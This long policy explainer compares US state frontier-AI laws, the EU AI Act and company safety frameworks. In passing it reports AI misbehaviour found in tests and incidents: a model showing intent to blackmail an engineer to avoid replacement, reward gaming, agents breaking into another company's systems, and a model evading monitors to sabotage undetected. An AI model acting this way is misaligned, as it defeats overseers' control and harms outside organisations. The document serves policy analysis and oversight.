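# Frontier AI safety rules compared: US state laws, the EU AI Act and voluntary company commitments

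## What are frontier AI safety rules, and what three kinds exist?

Frontier AI safety rules are laws and company policies meant to stop the most capable AI models from causing severe harm, such as a mass-casualty attack or a crippling hack. There are three kinds. The first is US state laws, which California, New York and Illinois have passed. The second is the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI in general and puts extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models. The third is the voluntary policies that developers of these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, publish on how they will test for dangers and respond to them.

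All three kinds of rules are recent. The first joint company pledges date from 2023, the first state law took effect in January 2026, and the EU could not enforce its rules for these models until August 2026.

### Frontier models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images, programming or operating a computer, whereas older systems did one. Developers build these models by deep learning. A network of simple processing units works through an enormous collection of text, images or sound, and whenever its output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights. The weights are numbers, and a thief who copies them has the model, so securing them is a continuing concern in every regime.

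Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The group changes quickly. The examples California legislators had in September 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Few companies can afford to compete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

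### Why governments and developers fear severe harm

Hacking, biological attacks and loss of control dominate the debate over frontier AI safety. California legislators named all three in the opening findings of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The worry about weapons is that a model could stand in for an expert. A search engine may lead someone to a list of deadly pathogens, but a model can pull scattered research together and guide a beginner through the steps. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 53* (2025) describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got around several chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, had four candidate pandemic pathogens and detailed protocols for making them. The exercise tested what chatbots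 would reveal, not whether a novice could do the laboratory work, and Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to judge how far material obstacles still hold novices back. Even so, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. In one competition, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can also use AI to find and patch vulnerabilities, and it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more.

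Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The underlying problem is that developers train models by rewarding results, and the reward may not match what they wanted. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, once trained a system to score points in a boat-racing game. It scored best by circling a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race. Newer models have shown more worrying behaviour in tests. In one experiment, researchers led Claude 4 to believe that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and its response showed an intent to blackmail the engineer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that these were research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the size of the risk.

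Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence up to December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a true loss of control. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke out of company testing and entered other organisations' systems. By November, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), described formerly hypothetical risks as documented, citing models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such break-ins are much less serious than a permanent loss of control, but they show that a model can act beyond the limits its developer set.

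Legislators have had to decide before the evidence is complete. They risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It helps explain why the American laws mainly require companies to disclose information, which is useful even to a government that does not yet know what else to require.

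### Why training compute became the legal yardstick

A law on dangerous models must define which models it covers, but nobody can measure a model's danger before the model exists. The state laws and the AI Act therefore start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years.

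Compute is an attractive basis for a legal threshold partly because it has tracked capability. AI progress has come largely from using more resources in training, so frontier models have generally been the ones trained with the most compute. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, so they know in advance whether the law will apply. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies, which was one of the California legislature's stated aims.

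The objection to using compute is that it measures effort rather than danger. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made this point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and that the public would have a false sense of security. The Assembly committee's own analysis includes a good example. In 2022 researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The state laws cover only models designed for general use, so they would not cover a specialist tool like this one.

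Compute also becomes a less reliable measure of danger over time, because more efficient training lets developers build equally dangerous models with less of it. Bengio and colleagues add that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The state laws count the compute used for refinement but not for answering.

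Newsom nonetheless signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure, a year after the veto. To address the objection, the new law requires the California Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions still fit. The EU set a lower default figure and lets its regulator consider other signs of a model's power and reach. So compute is best understood as a first filter that is good at identifying the companies most likely to build something dangerous, but not at ranking the dangers.

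### Statute, regulation, code and promise

A statute binds a company whether or not the company agrees. California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (the Illinois Act) are statutes. In each state, a government agency receives the companies' reports, and the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue for a civil penalty, which is a non-criminal fine. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes this arrangement for California, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set out the same arrangement.

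The AI Act is an EU regulation, meaning legislation that applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. In the United States, "regulation" usually means a rule that an agency writes under a statute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. National authorities share the work of policing other AI systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

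Beneath the Act sits the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary. A company that signs it and follows it has a ready way of showing that it meets the Act's duties. A company that stays out owes exactly the same duties and has to demonstrate compliance by some other route. Refusing the code is therefore no escape from the law. (The EU has another code of practice, on labelling AI-generated content, which more than 180 organisations had signed by August 2026. It has little to do with catastrophic harm.)

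Companies also make voluntary commitments, usually through a safety framework, which is a published policy on how the company will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. The company writes the framework, decides whether it has followed it, and can rewrite it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allows their approaches to "evolve", provided that they explain the changes publicly. Where no law backs a commitment, a company that breaks it risks little more than damage to its reputation.

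### How the promises became raw material for the laws

These categories overlap because American state legislators based their laws on the companies' voluntary commitments. California's legislators noted in the findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so they made the practice compulsory. New York's legislators adopted the same finding almost word for word.

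California's SB 53 builds on the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, plan safeguards, protect unreleased weights, assign responsibility inside the company and explain the role of outsiders. SB 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers much the same ground. The Assembly committee called the bill "very light-touch". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but they do not have to meet a particular standard.

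The resulting law is unusual because a large developer breaks it by departing from its own framework, which makes a promise that once rested on reputation enforceable in court. Under SB 53, the company still writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The voluntary Seoul commitments go further than SB 53 in one respect. Their signatories promised that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they weigh such decisions but imposes no equivalent ban.

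Singer and colleagues defend the approach as "trust but verify". Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state lets them design the safeguards but makes them disclose their evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it, and the defence depends on that checking. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. An earlier version of SB 53 also required independent audits, starting in 2030, but its sponsors dropped them to reduce opposition. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028.

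Illinois could do this without starting from scratch because the three states' laws share most of their definitions and duties. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois Act as building on the other two to create a state-driven national standard. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises the industry, argues that this standard already exists in practice because developers run their models both in these states and nationwide. Europe reached a related result differently, with the AI Act setting the duties itself and the Code of Practice also asking its signatories for a safety framework.

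### The sequence, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: seven companies gave the White House voluntary commitments that included security testing before release, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023).
- May 2024: sixteen companies, including one from China, signed the Seoul commitments, which the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced.
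- August 2024: the EU AI Act entered into force, with its duties due to apply in stages.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- July 2025: the Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, the first law of its kind in the United States, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) noted.
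- December 2025: New York's governor signed the RAISE Act; Pozza, Scott and White (2026) date the amendments that gave it its present form to March 2026.
- July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act.
- 2 August 2026: the AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

In early December 2026 the regimes stand as follows.

| Regime | Legal force | Start date | Supervisor |
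|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | State statute | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | State statute | 1 January 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
| Illinois Act | State statute | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
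| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | EU regulation | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary code under the AI Act | July 2025 | AI Office, for signatories |
| Company safety frameworks | Promise, except where a statute requires compliance | From 2023, company by company | The company itself |

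## What do AI companies promise of their own accord, and how firm are the promises?

AI companies promise in their safety frameworks to look for dangerous abilities in their models and to add safeguards when they find them. They are much less firm about what they will do if the safeguards are not good enough. Anthropic used to promise to hold off training or releasing the model in that case, but in February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one that depends partly on what its competitors do.

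### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold, the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. It then tests new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company applies the safeguards that the framework ties to that level, typically filters that stop users from getting dangerous help and tighter security for the model's weights. It then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a company that cannot bring its safeguards up to the required level should also commit to pausing until it can.

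OpenAI went through these steps in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including cybersecurity, where the top threshold is "Critical". A model reaches that threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks for them. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

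On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning during training and testing and to interrupt risky actions.

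Further tests settled the matter. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

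OpenAI therefore needed safeguards against criminals using Astra and against Astra launching attacks without permission. It trained the model to refuse more reliably. When testers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI built a trap based on the July incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, concluded that it had "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm, and released the model on 3 September.

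The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did. It defined danger years before a model met the definition, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards. Some of the delay was instead due to the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. But the framework also let OpenAI decide which safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without detection. OpenAI went ahead because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. This argument is reasonable, but another company could have looked at the same evidence and waited.

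### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

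Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. A second list contains the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low, and the policy states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The lists differ most on AI that can automate AI research. For such AI, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even teams backed by the most capable states could not cause catastrophe by stealing the model. In its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security, thorough logging of its AI development, and published reports on the progress of both.

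Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The reasoning is coherent, but competition also makes pausing harder, so the new policy releases the company from its promise when the public would most want to rely on it.

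Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Two of the three promises below apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
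| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' efforts to reduce risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

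None of these requires a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is the case Anthropic said it was worried about. The company can still choose to pause, and version 3.1 added a sentence to make that clear. If Anthropic wants to justify going ahead largely because other companies' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

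Version 2 of OpenAI's framework also says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry. Each company could cite the others' risks to justify its own, without anyone having to decide that the overall risk was acceptable.

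The newest promise shared by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they and the chipmaker Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. Each also agrees to stop its models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. None of these commitments obliges a company to pause. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing, so each company could comply differently.

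### A threshold that Anthropic revised, then reached

A threshold is only useful if the company can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic has struggled with this for AI that speeds up AI research, where the worry is that each model helps build a better one faster than people can check the results. Under its policy, the threshold is met if models could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates "dramatically" (to at least double the normal rate), probably because of automation. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a year.

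In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition to exclude cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. It reasoned that the trend in such cases might simply continue instead of accelerating. Anthropic published this reasoning with the change and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to unpublished data and was less reassured than the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range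 of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for its newest model that it did not think that model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

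Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, and any duty to delay still depends on the competitors in the table above. When a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, the company must have at least one outside reviewer assess the full report. This review requirement is a real gain in openness, but the 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to hold back a model with inadequate safeguards at a dangerous level.

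### How the frameworks score

Twelve AI companies' safety frameworks scored poorly in a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. The researchers assessed each framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from standards in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

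The scores are low partly because they compare AI companies with nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers acknowledged that a young field would fall short of that standard. Comparing the AI companies with each other is more telling. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore does not come from unsolved science, because at least one company had already committed to each better practice.

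The gap was largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best practices of its peers would score 75% in this area, while the median score was 20%. Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail a senior officer responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks ordinarily have both, and AI companies could adopt them without a breakthrough in AI safety.

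Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. For loss of control, the companies typically described research they hoped would produce safeguards, rather than safeguards they already had.

The study measured what companies had written down, and a company may act more or less carefully than its framework suggests. The scores recorded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they depended partly on the researchers' judgement. Anthropic's 34% predates its February 2026 rewrite, so it is not a score for the current policy. The rewrite dropped the unconditional promise to pause but added regular risk reports and a route to outside review.

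### Which promises have companies kept?

By the time of the SaferAI study, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, so at least four of the sixteen Seoul signatories had not kept their promise to do so. The published frameworks were often vague about the promised thresholds for intolerable risk, as the scores on acceptable risk show. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

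Anthropic's rewrite is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to hold back any model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds, which included no condition about competitors. The company could reply that it still publishes an assessment of every major risk and explains why the benefits justify going ahead, but that is a different commitment.

Anthropic's record is better on smaller promises, and it is unusually well documented. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of its policy and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and had not designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It responded partly by loosening the rules. For example, it extended the interval between rounds of testing from three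 months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

More recently, Anthropic has met some targets early. It had aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that it finished in October 2026. It also published the *Risk Report* (2026) that METR reviewed, as its policy required. These examples suggest that companies can keep promises to do specific work by a specific date, even under commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence that a company would keep a promise to give up a lead, which would be a much greater sacrifice.

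### The push to slow down in autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, the idea that companies should jointly limit their speed gained unexpected support from the lawmakers behind the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois. On 4 September, they called on the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework with independent verification. They said the framework would not replace legislation, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

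A joint agreement would address the problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping the promise to pause. A company loses much less by slowing down if its competitors slow down too, and verification would let each company check that the others had slowed. Eight days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay with a similar aim. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The accord that both men signed later that month dealt with controls and audits.

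Anthropic then took some steps alone, which its chief executive presented in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as a demonstration of the rules he wanted governments to adopt. To improve its security and its next model's alignment, the company delayed the model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision and that the delay would grow if progress fell short. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable.

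Amodei called the six-week training delay substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it may have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect, and such forecasts are very uncertain, but the postponement would have to be more than ten times the estimate to approach six weeks.

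The 14-day wait looks more useful because it applies to the use of AI to speed up AI research. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Under the same model, that would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait, and preferred an early pause in AI research to allow time for an international agreement.

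It is also unclear whether Anthropic really slowed down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see training begin. It also noted that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. As the article conceded, this disclosure partly answers the doubt, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It is reasonable to believe that Anthropic postponed something, but outsiders still depend on the company for the dates and for the decision that its safety work is good enough to resume.

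### Are voluntary promises worth having?

The best argument for voluntary rules is that companies can act on them quickly. OpenAI announced a partial pause on Astra within days of the worrying test results, and one day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. Companies also have the models and most of the people who understand them, so they can write tests that a legislature could not. They also need room to correct mistakes. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance because its most accurate ones changed frequently, and a 2023 statute that named particular tests would have required obsolete ones by 2026.

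Voluntary promises can also spread. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice helps it recruit staff until others copy the practice. The history of safety frameworks gives this some support. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's rewrite but credits the company with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, and with an idea that legislators later put into SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

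The case against is that the same flexibility lets a company drop an inconvenient rule as well as correct a bad one, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it has done. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic changed some requirements when they became inconvenient and has now largely given up on hard commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including pausing. Commitments worded this way are difficult to enforce because it is hard to show that a company has broken them.

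Amodei has answered critics by listing choices that cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53 and its decision to hold back a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the costs were substantial. This record is a reason to trust the company more than its written policy alone would justify, but it is of limited use to the public, which also has to rely on frontier developers with no such record. Amodei himself proposes going well beyond voluntary action by letting governments block the release, and even the training, of models that present an unacceptable risk.

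Some laws make companies follow their safety frameworks, but companies have begun to write separate documents for those laws. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says this framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding rules on internal use. The companies' most ambitious promises may therefore be in documents that a state cannot enforce.

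## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

The three state laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a risk summary with each new model, and to tell the state about dangers from models they use internally. They also forbid developers from misleading anyone about catastrophic risk, meaning a defined set of dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. None of the laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach. Legislators in California and New York had passed bills that did, but Governor Newsom vetoed California's and Governor Kathy Hochul had New York's rewritten.

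### The stricter bills that came first

California's SB 1047 would have regulated a model from before its training until after its release. Before training, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and build a way to shut it down completely. The developer would then have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not have used or released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

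Newsom's veto message questioned size as a guide to danger. He also objected that SB 1047 imposed stringent standards without adequately considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The objection is sensible for many uses of AI, since a model that sorts job applications or runs a power grid can do harm that it could not do while writing poems. It is weaker for the dangers SB 1047 addressed, because a model could help someone build a weapon through an ordinary chat window, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started from a test environment.

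New York's original RAISE bill similarly barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the bill defined large developers by their spending on computing power, while the final law uses revenue. The bill also required a safety protocol. The public would have seen a redacted version, but the attorney general could have read all of it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

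Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Before the bill's main provisions took effect, the amendments of March 2026 replaced them with a text close to SB 53 that does not include the ban on deployment.

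Hochul's complaint has some merit, because nobody has an agreed way to measure the risk from a frontier model, and a company could not be sure in advance whether a release would be legal. But courts apply standards of reasonableness to doctors, drivers and manufacturers without an exact measure of risk, and even a vague ban would let someone outside the company challenge a reckless release. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself that its safeguards for Astra were sufficient, and a ban on unreasonable risk would have let an attorney general dispute that decision in court. Under the laws that passed, an attorney general can contest only whether the company followed its own framework and described the risk honestly.

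SB 53 kept several less contentious parts of SB 1047, including incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It also kept a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but work on the cluster can begin only if the legislature funds it.

### What a safety framework must cover under SB 53

SB 53 applies some duties to every frontier developer and reserves the heaviest for large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The main duty of a large developer is to have a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". According to the text in AGORA, the framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics:

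1. using national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to the test results;
4. reviewing the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
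6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering or theft, including by insiders;
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

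The list is broad enough to include internal use and theft by insiders, which a law limited to products on sale would not cover. But a company only has to describe its approach to each topic, and that approach may be modest. For example, a company could write in its framework that it invites outside evaluators when it considers them useful. The statute does not require a state agency to approve the framework before it takes effect.

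A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. To implement the framework, it has to set up the tests, staff and committees the framework describes, and to comply, it has to follow the framework in each decision, even when that delays a profitable launch. It must publish the framework conspicuously on its website, so that outsiders can compare its promises with its actions.

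SB 53 gives companies a reason to make precise promises about small matters but keep those about large matters vague. If a framework promises a round of tests every three months, a company that finishes a round three days late, as Anthropic once did under its voluntary policy, would break the law, although the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. If the framework says that the company "may consider" pausing when a model looks dangerous, the company can carry on without breaking the law. Companies have written separate compliance documents and left some of their more ambitious commitments out of them, which is consistent with this incentive.

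Companies may also rewrite their promises. They must review the framework at least once a year, and within 30 days of a material change they must publish the new version with a justification. The public may therefore learn of a weaker rule up to 30 days after the company adopts it. The statute sets no standard for the justification, but publishing it gives critics a dated document to dispute, as they did when Anthropic published its reasons for dropping the promise to pause.

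### Reports on new models and on internal use

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains little about safety. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

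Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how involved outside evaluators were, and what else they did to follow their frameworks. A company may include all of this in its system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. The law's main effect on companies that already published thorough system cards is that they must now continue to do so.

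SB 53 requires developers to publish the report before the release or at the same time. OpenAI published its safety overview of Astra on the day the model came out. With same-day publication, outsiders who find the evidence inadequate can't object until customers have the model. A waiting period would let them object earlier, but it would also delay every release, including harmless ones.

California's SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that a company keeps internal. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count. However, every three months large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may choose another reasonable schedule if they notify the office in writing.

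This is one of the more important duties in SB 53, because companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else sees them. But quarterly summaries can arrive too late. Less than four weeks separated OpenAI's August warning about Astra's hacking abilities from the model's release, so both could have fallen between two summaries. The duty also covers only the assessments that a company carries out, so a company that rarely assesses its internal use will have little to send.

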